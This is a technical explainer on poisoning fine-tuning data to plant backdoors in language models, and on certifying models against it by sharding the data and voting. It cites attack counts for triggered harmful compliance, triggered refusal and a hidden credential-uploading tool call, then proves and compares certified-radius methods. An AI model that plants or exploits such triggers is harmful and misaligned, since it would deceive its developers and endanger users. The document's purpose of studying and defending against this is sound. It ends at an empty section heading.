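# Certifying a fine-tuned language model against poisoned examples by splitting the data and voting

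## Poisoned fine-tuning data, and how many examples known attacks need

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker plants examples in a model's training data to teach it something its developer did not intend. Large language models can be poisoned during fine-tuning, when a developer adapts a general model to a particular job. Most defences try to find the planted examples. Another defence, which doesn't need to find them, splits the data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and lets the models vote. Each planted example can then corrupt only one vote, so a wide enough majority proves that no attack below a certain size changed the result. Whether that size is large enough to be useful depends on how few examples a real attack needs.

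### What fine-tuning is and what it can change

Fine-tuning continues the training of a model that has already learned language from a vast body of text (pretraining), using a far smaller dataset. Often a laboratory has also trained the model to behave as a helpful assistant before fine-tuning begins. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt x with a wanted answer y. Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to lower the average of −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to y after the prompt x. In preference fine-tuning, each example holds a prompt and two answers, one marked as better. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to use these examples. A developer can train a reward model to score answers and then optimise the language model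 against its scores, or can skip the reward model and directly raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adapters, which keep each large weight matrix W fixed and add a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that training changes only A and B. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, A and B together have about 262,000 entries, compared with 16.8 million in W. This reduction makes it practical to fine-tune many copies of one model, as a voting scheme requires. Adapters offer no protection against poisoning, and several of the attacks below worked on models that used them.

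Fine-tuning can change a model's refusals as easily as its tone. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, distinguish two kinds of damage. In safety drift, the model becomes more willing in general to answer harmful requests, or starts refusing harmless ones. In a backdoor, the model behaves normally until a phrase or pattern in the prompt, called a trigger, switches on behaviour that an attacker planted. Drift can happen without an attacker, since Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) note in *Beyond Average Safety* that safety behaviour can degrade even when the fine-tuning data is benign. Limiting the number of poisoned examples does not prevent that kind of drift. Nor does a proof that poisoning did not change a model's answer show that the answer is safe, because a model fine-tuned only on the clean data could have given the same unsafe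 answer.

### Poisoned examples and the size of an attack

A poisoned example is a training example that an attacker has inserted or altered to change the trained model's behaviour. In most of the attacks below, it pairs a prompt containing a trigger with the answer the attacker wants. In preference data, the attacker can instead swap the "better" and "worse" labels whenever the trigger is present.

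The attack size b is the number of insertions plus deletions needed to turn the clean training set into the poisoned one. Inserting 50 examples gives b = 50, but altering 50 gives b = 100 because each alteration counts as one deletion and one insertion. Attack studies usually report only the number of poisoned examples, so comparing their results with a proof requires checking whether the attacker inserted or altered examples.

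In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) list public instruction sets, crowd workers and user interactions among the sources of fine-tuning data. An annotator, a data vendor or an ordinary user might therefore be able to add a few poisoned examples. It is less clear how often this could succeed in practice. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) consider attackers who infiltrate a developer's external contractors, but acknowledge that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of planting text on the public web.

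Counting poisoned examples can't measure attacks in which someone edits a model's weights directly or publishes a tampered adapter for others to download, both of which Li and colleagues include. It also can't measure a backdoor that was already in the starting model.

### An upper and a lower limit on the same quantity

For a given clean training set, training procedure and prompt, let b\* be the smallest number of insertions and deletions of training examples that can change the property of the output the developer cares about, such as whether the model refuses. Nobody knows b\* for a large language model trained in the usual way, but it can be bounded from above and below.

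Attack experiments give an upper bound on b\*. If an attack of size 50 succeeds, then b\* ≤ 50, and a better attack may need fewer examples. A certificate gives a lower bound. It is a proof that, for a given prompt, no attack up to a stated size could have changed a stated property of the output. The largest size it covers is the certified radius, so a certified radius of 10 means b\* > 10. Together, these results show that b\* is between 11 and 50. For sizes 11 to 49, there is neither a known attack that works nor a proof that none can.

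*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) makes this relation exact for very small models by writing the attacker's choices, the training steps and the final test as one optimisation problem. Every feasible solution is a working attack, and every bound on the optimum is a certificate. When the problem is solved completely, the strongest attack found matches the certified bound.

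A developer can use published attack counts to judge whether a certified radius is of a useful order of magnitude, but not to find the point at which a voting ensemble would fail. An attack that succeeds with about 250 documents does not show that 249 are harmless, and no experiment can show that. An attack and a certificate bound the same b\* from above and below only when both concern the same training procedure. The attacks in this literature target single models, and a voting ensemble is a different procedure with its own b\*. Attack studies also report a success rate averaged over many triggered prompts, while a certificate concerns one prompt at a time.

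### What Souly and colleagues measured

The most systematic counts of how many poisoned examples an attack needs come from Souly and colleagues. Their main fine-tuning experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight assistant model from Meta. Each training set mixed ordinary instructions, harmful questions followed by refusals, and poisoned examples, which were harmful questions containing a trigger and followed by harmful answers. Each set had as many refusals as poisoned examples, so a set of 1,000 with 100 poisoned examples also had 100 refusals and 800 ordinary instructions. The researchers trained the model for one pass over the data, varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and repeated each setting five times. Another language model graded the answers as compliance or refusal.

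The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. One model, trained with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger phrase. It refused all harmful requests without the trigger and 93% of those with a similar but wrong phrase.

Souly and colleagues also fitted a formula to the Llama runs. With k poisoned examples among N, it puts the success rate at 0.86 · N^(−0.86^k). Evaluating it gives these values:

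| Poisoned examples (k) | Success at N = 1,000 | Success at N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 85% |

A hundredfold increase in data raises the number of poisoned examples needed for success on half of the triggered prompts only from about 17 to about 20. These values come from a smooth curve, not from direct measurements. The curve cannot exceed 86%, although the model described above reached 96%, and the researchers warn that small changes to the data or to the permitted operations can yield a different equation. Under any such change, the success rate still depends little on N.

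They then repeated the work on GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The harmful-compliance backdoor needed more poisoned examples there than on Llama, and the reason is unclear because the service's training method is undisclosed. In a second task, the researchers altered question-and-answer pairs so that a trigger made the model answer in German. The success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples needed depended far more on the training settings than on the amount of clean data. With 1,000 training examples, lowering the learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

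An attack's success also depends on when the poisoned examples appear and on any later training. When the poisoned examples came at the very end of Llama's fine-tuning, 100 were enough but 20 were not, and training on 100,000 further clean examples reduced an installed backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, 100 corrective examples (German questions with English answers) cut the German backdoor's success rate below 30%. These examples targeted the planted behaviour, which a developer would normally not know.

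In their pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models had seen more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant, and harder ones may need more documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that when a 4-billion-parameter model was poisoned at rates of 0.01% and 0.0005%, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the final training stage. These were single runs, so the attack's failure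 is suggestive at most.

### Smaller and larger counts

Earlier attacks had needed only low hundreds of poisoned examples, or fewer, for some behaviours. According to Souly and colleagues, Wan and colleagues attacked T5, an older text-to-text model, in 2023 and needed as few as 100 poisoned instruction examples to make it treat chosen words and phrases as negative. In the same year, Rando and Tramèr found preference data more resistant. When they poisoned less than about 5% of the pairs, they could not produce a backdoor that worked on every request. Part of that resistance seems to come from the reward model between the data and the language model. Sanderson and colleagues used DPO on a small Qwen model and reached 100% success by poisoning 2% of the pairs.

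Attacks on supervised fine-tuning data now commonly need tens of examples. Sanderson and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught refusal. Altering 90 of the refusal examples (2%) gave the attack a success rate above 90% on harmful prompts containing the trigger. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) needed about 50 poisoned examples in training sets of 1,000 to 10,000. Each paired a harmful question containing a trigger with the single word "Sure", so the poisoned answers contained nothing harmful. Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters then gave harmful answers to new triggered questions, with success rates of up to about 80%. GPT-3.5 usually wrote "Sure" and stopped.

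The smallest counts come from Muhamed and colleagues, who studied which examples an attacker should choose. Earlier studies mostly picked poisoned examples at random. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned a model on hundreds of different poison sets, trained a small predictor on the outcomes, used it to rank many more sets, and tested only the most promising. On Llama-3-8B, the attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80% when only the choice of examples varied. Nine well-chosen examples among 900 clean ones made the model refuse 80% of ordinary requests that carried the trigger, compared with an average of 20% for nine random examples. Five examples among 1,000 clean ones made it agree to 58% of harmful requests that carried the trigger. On Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, two examples among 200 clean ones produced triggered refusals 72% of the time.

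These figures should be discounted somewhat. The clean sets were tiny, and the Llama models trained on them for 50 to 100 passes, whereas Souly and colleagues used one. "Agreement" meant only that the model wrote the phrase "Sure, I can help with that", so the 58% does not measure how often it gave harmful help. Doubling the clean data cut success to 0% under the full-batch training used to select the examples, but success still reached 71% with some random seeds under ordinary mini-batch training. The attacker also needs hundreds of trial runs, presumably on a similar model of their own. Even so, the result weakens any reassurance from counts based on random samples, because a certificate has to hold against the best-chosen examples, not just an average attack.

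Some behaviours need many more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to add a hidden command that uploads the user's credentials once the system date reaches a chosen year. They counted a run as successful only if the command fired on at least 90% of triggered requests, a stricter standard than most. Across 161 runs, none succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common from about 1,000. Near the boundary, changing only the random seed moved the share of triggered requests on which the command fired between 23% and 99.7%.

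### Why detection gives no bound, and which other proofs exist

Filters and backdoor tests can stop real attacks, but neither gives a number of poisoned examples below which every attack fails, because each depends on the poison or the behaviour having a recognisable form. A filter for harmful answers will not flag the word "Sure". Testing a suspicious batch by training on it alone can also mislead. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) made 5,000 poisoned examples from number lists containing no German. A model trained on these alone never answered in German, but when the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, the same poison produced German answers to 72% of prompts that contained the trigger name. Tests of the finished model can miss a backdoor too, since a tester who does not know the trigger may never type it. In experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, clean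 preference training reduced a backdoor's success rate to nearly zero, but poisoned reward data that did almost nothing by itself then restored the behaviour. Entesari and Fazlyab's defence sets a numerical limit on the fraction of examples in the developer's own safety set on which fine-tuning makes the model markedly worse. This is a sensible control on drift, but the limit does not involve the number of poisoned examples, and it does not cover a trigger missing from the safety set.

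Voting is one of several ways to prove a bound. Another is to track every set of weights that an attack could have produced. The developer replaces each weight with an interval and widens the intervals at every training step to cover all permitted changes to the data. This works with ordinary training and with neural networks, but the intervals can grow so wide that they rule nothing out. On the small benchmarks that Sosnin and colleagues used, with 80 to 320 training points, existing methods of this type certified an accuracy of 0%, which the researchers attributed to the small size of the datasets. Their own method, based on exact integer programming, avoids overly wide intervals but needs much more computation. They applied it to models with a single linear layer, and on a set of 100 points they could prove the exact worst case within an hour only for up to five flipped labels.

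Differential privacy adds calibrated noise during training, so that inserting or deleting one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more noise. For an attack that inserts or deletes b examples, the factor is at most e^(bε). With ε = 1 and b = 5, an unsafe answer with a probability of 0.1% could rise to at most about 15%. The guarantee weakens exponentially as the attack grows, and Sosnin and colleagues describe the results against poisoning so far as statistical guarantees in limited settings. The proof for a vote depends on how many of the separately trained models an attacker can affect, so it requires no noise or analysis of the weights.

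### Attack counts to hold against a certified radius

The table gives the attack size for each fine-tuning result. An inserted example adds one to the size and an altered example adds two. If an experiment could be counted either way, the table gives both sizes. A certified radius of 10 would be larger than the sizes in the first three rows and smaller than all the others.

| Study and model | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Other training data | Success on triggered prompts | Attack size b |
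|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muhamed and colleagues, Kimi-K2.5 | Refuses ordinary requests | 2, selected | 200 | 72% | 2 |
| Muhamed and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Agrees to harmful requests | 5, selected | 1,000 | 58% | 5 |
| Muhamed and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Refuses ordinary requests | 9, selected | 900 | 80% | 9 |
| Tan and colleagues, Llama models | Answers harmful requests | about 50 | about 1,000–10,000 | up to about 80% | 50–100 |
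| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo | Switches to German | 50–90 | about 1,000–100,000 | over 80% | 100–180 |
| Sanderson and colleagues, Llama and Qwen models | Answers harmful requests | 90 | 24,410 | over 90% | 180 |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Answers harmful requests | 100 | 900 | 96% | 100–200 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Adds a hidden tool call | about 1,000 | 795–3,181 | at least 90% | about 1,000 |

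## The basic guarantee: one poisoned example can change only one vote

The standard way to get a certified radius from a vote comes from image classification. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) applied splitting and voting to image classifiers and proved how the winning label's lead over the runner-up determines the radius. The proof doesn't depend on the inputs being images, so it also applies to fine-tuned language models whose answers fall into a fixed list of options, such as "refuse" and "comply".

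### Splitting, training and voting

The developer splits the data into S disjoint parts, called shards, and assigns each example to a shard by a hash of its content. A hash function turns any piece of data into a whole number by a fixed rule, and the remainder after dividing that number by S gives the shard. Levine and Feizi used the sum of each image's pixel values as the hash. An example's shard depends only on its own content, so inserting, deleting or reordering other examples cannot change it. If the developer instead assigned examples to shards in rotation, following file order, one example inserted at the top of the file would push every later example into the next shard, and all S shards could change.

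The developer then trains one shard model on each shard. Training has to be deterministic, so that the same set of examples always produces the same model. Neural network training normally depends on the order of the data and on random numbers, so Levine and Feizi sorted the images within each shard and set the random seed from the shard's number. The training recipe they had adopted scaled images with constants computed from the whole training set. This would have let one poisoned image influence every network, so they computed the constants separately for each shard.

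Every shard model casts one vote on each prompt, and the option with the most votes wins. A rule fixed in advance settles ties. Levine and Feizi broke ties in favor of the class with the lower number, while a developer worried about harmful requests could break them in favor of refusal.

### The radius and its proof

For a given prompt, let n_a be the number of shard models that vote for option a, and let w be the winner. For each rival a, let t_a be 1 if the tie rule prefers a to w, and 0 if it prefers w. The certified radius r is the smallest value, over all rivals a, of

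⌊(n_w − n_a − t_a) / 2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The proof takes four steps.

1. Take any other training set that differs from this one by b insertions and deletions, with b ≤ r. Each insertion or deletion changes the contents of one shard, so at most b shards differ.
2. A shard with the same contents produces the same model, and therefore the same vote. At most b votes differ.
3. The worst a changed vote can do is leave w and go to a rival a, which reduces the lead n_w − n_a by 2. After b changes the lead has fallen by at most 2b.
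4. Since b ≤ r, the remaining lead is at least t_a. That is 0 where w would win a tie and 1 where it would lose one, so w still beats every rival.

Step 3 assumes that a single poisoned example can make a shard model vote however the attacker likes. The formula is exact against such an attacker, because r + 1 poisoned examples in r + 1 different shards can overturn the result. In practice, changing a shard model's vote usually takes more than one poisoned example, so the true b\* of an ensemble may be well above r + 1, but vote counts alone cannot prove it.

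Suppose S = 20, and 17 shard models vote to refuse a request while 3 vote to comply. If ties go to refusal, the radius is (17 − 3)/2 = 7. Seven changed votes make it 10 to 10, which still counts as a refusal, and an eighth makes it 9 to 11. If ties go to compliance, the radius is ⌊(17 − 3 − 1)/2⌋ = 6, because the seventh changed vote now changes the result. Breaking ties by coin toss also gives 6, since the proof has to allow for the toss resulting in compliance. With two options and an odd number of shards, ties are impossible, so the tie-breaking rule makes no difference.

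With only two options, the radius is roughly S times the amount by which the winner's share of the vote exceeds one half. Here the winner's share is 85%, which is 35 points above half, so the radius is 35% of 20, or 7. More options can raise or lower the radius, because only the strongest rival matters. A vote of 10, 5 and 5 has a lead of 5 and a radius of 2, while a vote of 10, 9 and 1 has a lead of 1 and a radius of 0.

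### The ceiling of S/2, and the price of a replacement

Even a unanimous vote has a radius of at most S/2, so 20 shard models can never certify more than 10. An attacker who controls more than half the votes controls the majority, whatever the other models do. (Requiring more than a majority before the ensemble complies moves this limit for refusals, a change that belongs with the design of the vote.)

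A radius of 7 covers only the two smallest attack sizes tabulated earlier, 2 and 5. The next smallest is 9. Sanderson and colleagues used an attack of size 180 on 24,500 examples, and certifying against it would take at least 360 shards and a unanimous vote. Each shard would then hold about 68 examples.

A replaced example counts as two in the attack size. It can change two votes because the new version may hash to a different shard, so a radius of 7 covers three replacements but not four. But if the attacker can change only the answers and the hash uses only the prompt, an altered example stays in its shard and affects only one vote. A radius of 7 then covers seven such changes. Levine and Feizi used the same property for attacks that only change image labels.

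### What the certificate compares

The developer calculates the radius r from the trained ensemble, whose training data may already contain poison. The guarantee still holds, because the proof applies to any training set and covers every other set within r insertions and deletions of it. So if the developer's data is a poisoned version of a clean set within that distance, training on the clean set would have given the same answer.

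The certificate therefore guarantees an answer only if the number of poisoned examples is no greater than the radius. Suppose that clean data would have produced 11 votes to refuse and 9 to comply, and an attacker inserts 8 examples that change 8 of the refusals to compliance. The ensemble now complies by 17 votes to 3 and, with ties going to refusal, the developer computes a radius of 6 for that answer. The certificate is still correct, because it covers attacks of at most 6 examples and this one used 8. An attacker who changes the ensemble's answer can leave the bad answer with a radius that looks reassuring, though it is always smaller than the number of examples inserted. The developer has to judge from the data's source how many poisoned examples it might plausibly contain.

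### Prompts that contain a trigger

The proof fixes one prompt and varies the training data. It holds whatever the prompt contains, including a trigger, as long as the vote is taken on the prompt exactly as received. If a refusal is certified at radius 7 on a prompt with a trigger, the ensemble would also have refused that same prompt if up to 7 insertions or deletions of training examples had never happened.

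A radius measured on clean test prompts does not carry over to prompts that contain the attacker's trigger. For example, 20 shard models trained on clean data might all refuse a harmful request, which gives a radius of 10. If the trigger is an odd phrase, adding it to the request might switch six votes even though none of the models has been poisoned. The vote is then 14 to 6 and the radius is 4, so five well-placed poisoned examples could make the ensemble comply. The developer cannot check for this beforehand without knowing the trigger, but can compute the radius for each prompt as it arrives.

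Liu, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning*, measured both kinds of radius for a related voting method. Their average certified size on the CIFAR-10 image set was 359.0 for clean test images and 357.5 for the same images with a white patch, two pixels by two, in one corner. They attribute the similarity to the patch being so small that it rarely changed a network's prediction. A trigger phrase can change the meaning of a prompt far more than four pixels change a photograph, so the similarity is weak evidence about text.

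Papers seem to disagree about whether voting protects against backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) says it does, assuming that the trigger would fail on models trained without poison. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni) says that earlier defences usable with any type of model either cannot handle backdoor attacks or do not give effective certificates. The disagreement is largely about what counts as success. Voting proves that poisoning did not change the answer to the triggered prompt, but this answer may still differ from the answer to the same prompt without the trigger. If the trigger phrase works as a jailbreak, meaning wording that gets a model to comply even without poisoning, the ensemble may comply and its answer may still have a large certified radius.

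*PECAN* (2023), by the same three researchers, combines the two kinds of proof to cover changes to the input as well. It trains networks on disjoint parts of the data, then uses an existing type of certificate to prove that a network's output stays the same under limited changes to its input. Such a proof needs a limit on how far the trigger can alter the input, which is easier to state for pixels than for a phrase an attacker may write freely.

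### What the vote cost in accuracy on images

Each shard model learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on three standard image sets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10), and 43 types of German traffic sign (GTSRB). They trained a small convolutional network from scratch on each shard of clean data. The median radius in the table is the largest attack size at which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified.

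| Image set | S | Images per shard | Median radius | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | none | 44.5% | 23.2% |
| GTSRB | 50 | about 780 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
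| GTSRB | 100 | about 390 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% |

Models can learn to recognize digits from a few dozen examples, so the radius reaches the hundreds with little loss of accuracy. The loss is much larger on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues trained a different, larger network on that entire dataset and reached 95.3%, about 25 points above the vote of 50 models. At S = 1,000, the vote labels fewer than half the test images correctly, so there is no median radius.

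The median understates how much extra shards can help against larger attacks. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) reran the method in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* and reported the share of test images that were both correct and certified at several attack sizes. For the two smaller CIFAR-10 ensembles, the share at size 10 was 46.4% with 50 shards and 44.3% with 250. At size 20, it was 19.4% with 50 shards and 34.0% with 250. A developer's choice of S therefore depends on which attack sizes they want to defend against, because defending against larger ones means more wrong answers when nobody attacks.

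In digit classification with 3,000 shards, the average network was right only half the time, but the vote was right 93% of the time because the wrong votes were spread over nine other digits. When the models vote only on whether to refuse or comply, all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, so more than half of the shard models must be right on a prompt for the ensemble to be right.

On a harder task, the loss in accuracy appeared with very few shards. Wang and Feizi used ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. One network trained on all the data classified 52.5% of test images correctly, compared with 35.9% for a vote of three networks and 18.3% for a vote of sixteen. They used narrower networks for the votes to save computation, but this explains little of the loss. A network as narrow as those in their vote of four reached 50.7% when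 trained on all the data, while the vote of four reached 32.1%. The gap shrank when they made the task coarser. When the right class only had to appear among 100 guesses, accuracy fell from 97.0% for one network to 83.2% for sixteen. Choosing between refusal and compliance is similarly coarse, but these results don't measure how well the models write.

All these networks started from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining. They used bagging, which trains each network on a random sample of the data instead of a fixed shard. The samples can overlap, and the certificate is statistical, with a 0.1% chance of being wrong in their experiments. With networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the vote scored 56.6%, compared with 95.3% for one network trained on everything. They then used an image model that OpenAI had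 pretrained on 400 million captioned images, and trained only a final layer on each sample. The vote scored 90.7%, compared with 95.4% for a single model built the same way, and the average certified size rose from 20.7 to 359.0.

That is the most encouraging result here for language models, because it suggests that most of the accuracy loss comes from learning everything from one small sample. It depends on the pretrained model being clean, because every voter shares that model and a backdoor in it could change all the votes at once.

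### Attacks larger than the certified radius

An ensemble can still resist some attacks that exceed its radius. Wang and Feizi pasted a black square, 16 pixels wide, onto randomly chosen ImageNet training images and changed their labels to one target class. With 32 altered images, an attack size of 64, the square sent 70% of triggered test images to the target class against a single network and 23% against a vote of sixteen networks, whose radius can never exceed 8. With 128 altered images, the success rates rose to 95% against the single network and 84% against the vote, and with 384 the vote gave almost no protection. A single-pixel trigger was much harder to learn. With 1,281 altered images, it worked on 67% of test images against one network and 0.35% against the vote of sixteen.

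This is probably because each network receives only some of the poisoned examples, and a network needs a certain number of them to learn the trigger. Souly and colleagues found that the success of attacks on language models also depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their proportion, so a vote among language models may well resist attacks somewhat beyond its radius. But Wang and Feizi's attacker scattered the poisoned examples at random, and an attacker who could choose where they went would concentrate them in a bare majority of the shards.

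They consider it a misconception that an attacker can easily choose shards this way. They propose replacing the sum of pixel values with a randomly weighted sum, modulo a large prime, which makes it harder to control which shard an example lands in. Such a hash improves resistance in practice but leaves the radius unchanged, because the proof already allows for an attacker who picks the best shards.

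### Finite Aggregation: using each part of the data several times

The basic proof assumes that every poisoned example does the worst possible damage, moving one vote from the winner to its strongest rival. Wang, Levine and Feizi developed Finite Aggregation, which allows a less pessimistic assumption. The developer picks a reuse number d, splits the data by hash into S × d small parts, and trains S × d models on d parts each. Every model still sees about 1/S of the data. A poisoned example now reaches d models, but there are d times as many models in total.

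The gain comes from knowing which models share a part. For each part, the developer adds up how much poisoning it could reduce the winner's lead over a given rival: 2 for each of its models that votes for the winner, 1 for each that votes for a third option, and 0 for each that votes for the rival. The winner is safe from an attack of size b if, for every rival, the total damage from the b most damaging parts is too small to erase the lead, with the usual allowance for ties.

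In their small example, the basic method has six networks. Three vote "cat", and the other three vote "dog", "deer" and "bird". One poisoned example can turn a cat vote into a dog vote, which leaves cat and dog tied on two. With d = 2, there are twelve networks with the same proportions, so six vote for cat and two for each of the others. Each part of the data feeds two networks, and in this example no part feeds two that both vote "cat". One poisoned example can therefore remove at most one cat vote and add at most two dog votes, so cat still wins by 5 to 4.

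If the models are unanimous, every part has the maximum damage and the radius is again S/2. The method cannot raise that maximum, but it helps modestly when votes are divided. On CIFAR-10 with S = 50 and d = 32, the share of images classified correctly and certified at attack size 10 rose from 46.4% to 50.3%. Using the new certificate instead of the basic one on the same networks increased the radius for 38% of test images, by an average of 1.2. The largest gain at any attack size tested was 3.1 percentage points on MNIST and 4.8 on GTSRB. Accuracy without an attack barely changed. The method required training 1,600 networks instead of 50, which is hard to justify when each one is a fine-tuned language model.

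### Run-Off Election: a second round between the top two

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that requires less computation. In an ordinary vote, a model that picks a third option doesn't affect which of the two leaders wins, even though its internal scores rank them. The method adds a second round in which every model votes for whichever of the top two it scores higher.

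Suppose that five of eleven models vote "cat", four "dog", one "bird" and one "deer". In a single round, one poisoned example can switch a cat vote to dog, which then wins 5 to 4, so the radius is 0. In a second round, every model chooses between the top two labels, cat and dog. If the bird and deer models both score cat above dog, cat wins this round 7 to 4, and one changed vote still leaves it ahead 6 to 5. One changed vote in the first round also cannot push cat out of the top two or lift bird or deer past dog, so the radius is 1.

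An attacker generally has more ways to interfere with two rounds of voting than with one. They can eliminate the winner in the first round by making two rivals overtake it, or get a third option into the second round and make it win there. Rezaei and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the number of insertions and deletions each route needs and take the smallest.

| Method | Networks trained | Certified at size 5 | At size 10 | At size 15 | At size 20 |
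|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic vote | 50 | 58.1% | 46.4% | 33.5% | 19.4% |
| Finite Aggregation, d = 32 | 1,600 | 61.3% | 50.3% | 36.0% | 19.9% |
| Run-Off Election | 50 | 59.8% | 49.1% | 36.0% | 21.3% |
| Both together, d = 32 | 1,600 | 62.6% | 52.6% | 38.8% | 22.0% |

The second round needs no extra training, and at the larger attack sizes it matches or beats Finite Aggregation, even when Finite Aggregation uses 32 times as many networks. With S = 250, training took about 3 hours on one graphics card, compared with about 47 hours for Finite Aggregation at d = 16. The second round improved on the basic vote by up to 4.7 points on MNIST and 4.0 on GTSRB. Accuracy without an attack can fall slightly, because the second round also counts models that had misjudged the image.

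A run-off might increase the radius when there are many possible labels, but it can't when a developer sorts answers into only two, such as "refuse" and "comply". Both options reach the second round, every model votes as before, and the radius stays the same.

Rezaei and colleagues also tested a simpler way to use extra computing power, suggested by an anonymous reviewer. They trained several networks on each shard with different random seeds and averaged their scores into one vote. The proof still holds because a poisoned example can affect only the networks trained on its own shard. With 16 networks per shard, the share certified at attack size 20 rose from 19.4% to 26.0%, more than either refinement to the vote counting achieved. With 32 per shard, they report 47.0%, but none of their other settings showed a comparable jump, so 26.0% is the safer guide.

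## Splitting the data and training the shard models

Adding shards raises the maximum certified radius but leaves each shard model with fewer training examples. The developer has to choose the number of shards, S, before training, and can base much of that choice on arithmetic.

### How many shards a target attack size needs

When a share p of the shard models votes for the winner of two options, and ties go to the winner, the radius is about (p − ½)S. Tolerating an attack of size b therefore takes

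S = b / (p − ½)

shards, rounded up. An attack size of 250 is larger than all those tabulated earlier except the hidden tool call's. Certifying against it takes 500 shards if every model agrees and 715 if 85% do. With N = 20,000, each of the 715 shards holds about 28 examples. The table gives more cases for the same N.

| Attack size to tolerate | All models agree | 85% agree | 70% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
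| 10 | 20 shards of 1,000 | 29 shards of 690 | 50 shards of 400 |
| 50 | 100 shards of 200 | 143 shards of 140 | 250 shards of 80 |
| 100 | 200 shards of 100 | 286 shards of 70 | 500 shards of 40 |
| 250 | 500 shards of 40 | 715 shards of 28 | 1,250 shards of 16 |

These shard sizes are averages. A hash scatters examples at random, so among 715 shards the smallest would probably hold about 13 examples and the largest about 46. Levine and Feizi measured the effect of this unevenness in a variant of their method that defends only against changed labels. Because they could trust the images, they sorted them and divided them evenly among the shards. With 3,000 shards of 20 digits, even shards raised the median radius from 606 to 645. With 250 shards of 200 CIFAR-10 images, they made no difference. A developer who cannot trust the prompts has to accept uneven shards, because if examples were dealt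 out from a sorted list, one inserted example could move all the later ones to different shards.

Smaller shards usually produce worse models, which agree less, so the developer cannot choose the level of agreement freely. Let p(n) be the share of models that vote for the winner when each is trained on n examples. Since S = N/n, the radius is about N(p(n) − ½)/n. Suppose that N = 20,000 and that agreement on some prompt is 65% with 20 examples per shard, 90% with 50 and 97% with 100. The radii are then 150, 160 and 94, so shards of 50 give the largest radius, although shards of 100 give better models. Because p(n) differs between prompts, the developer has to decide which prompts matter most when choosing a shard size.

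Wang and Feizi propose using a few trial models to estimate the largest S that still gives the accuracy the developer wants. On their reduced ImageNet images, a vote of three networks scored about 3 percentage points higher than a single network trained on a third of the data, and a vote of sixteen scored about 7 points higher than one trained on a sixteenth. When the right class only had to appear among 100 guesses, the vote of sixteen was about 11 points ahead. Because these gains were modest, they suggest assuming that the ensemble will be about as accurate as one shard model. If one model needs n examples to reach the desired accuracy, S should be at most N/n, which they call the data-to-complexity ratio.

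Finding n this way takes little time. Training one network on a sixteenth of the images took 0.2 hours, while training the baseline network on all of them took 5.3. Training all sixteen took only 2.9 hours because Wang and Feizi also divided each network's width by the square root of S. A developer who fine-tunes a fixed starting model cannot shrink it this way, but the total training compute still need not grow much with S, since each example goes to only one shard model.

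### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

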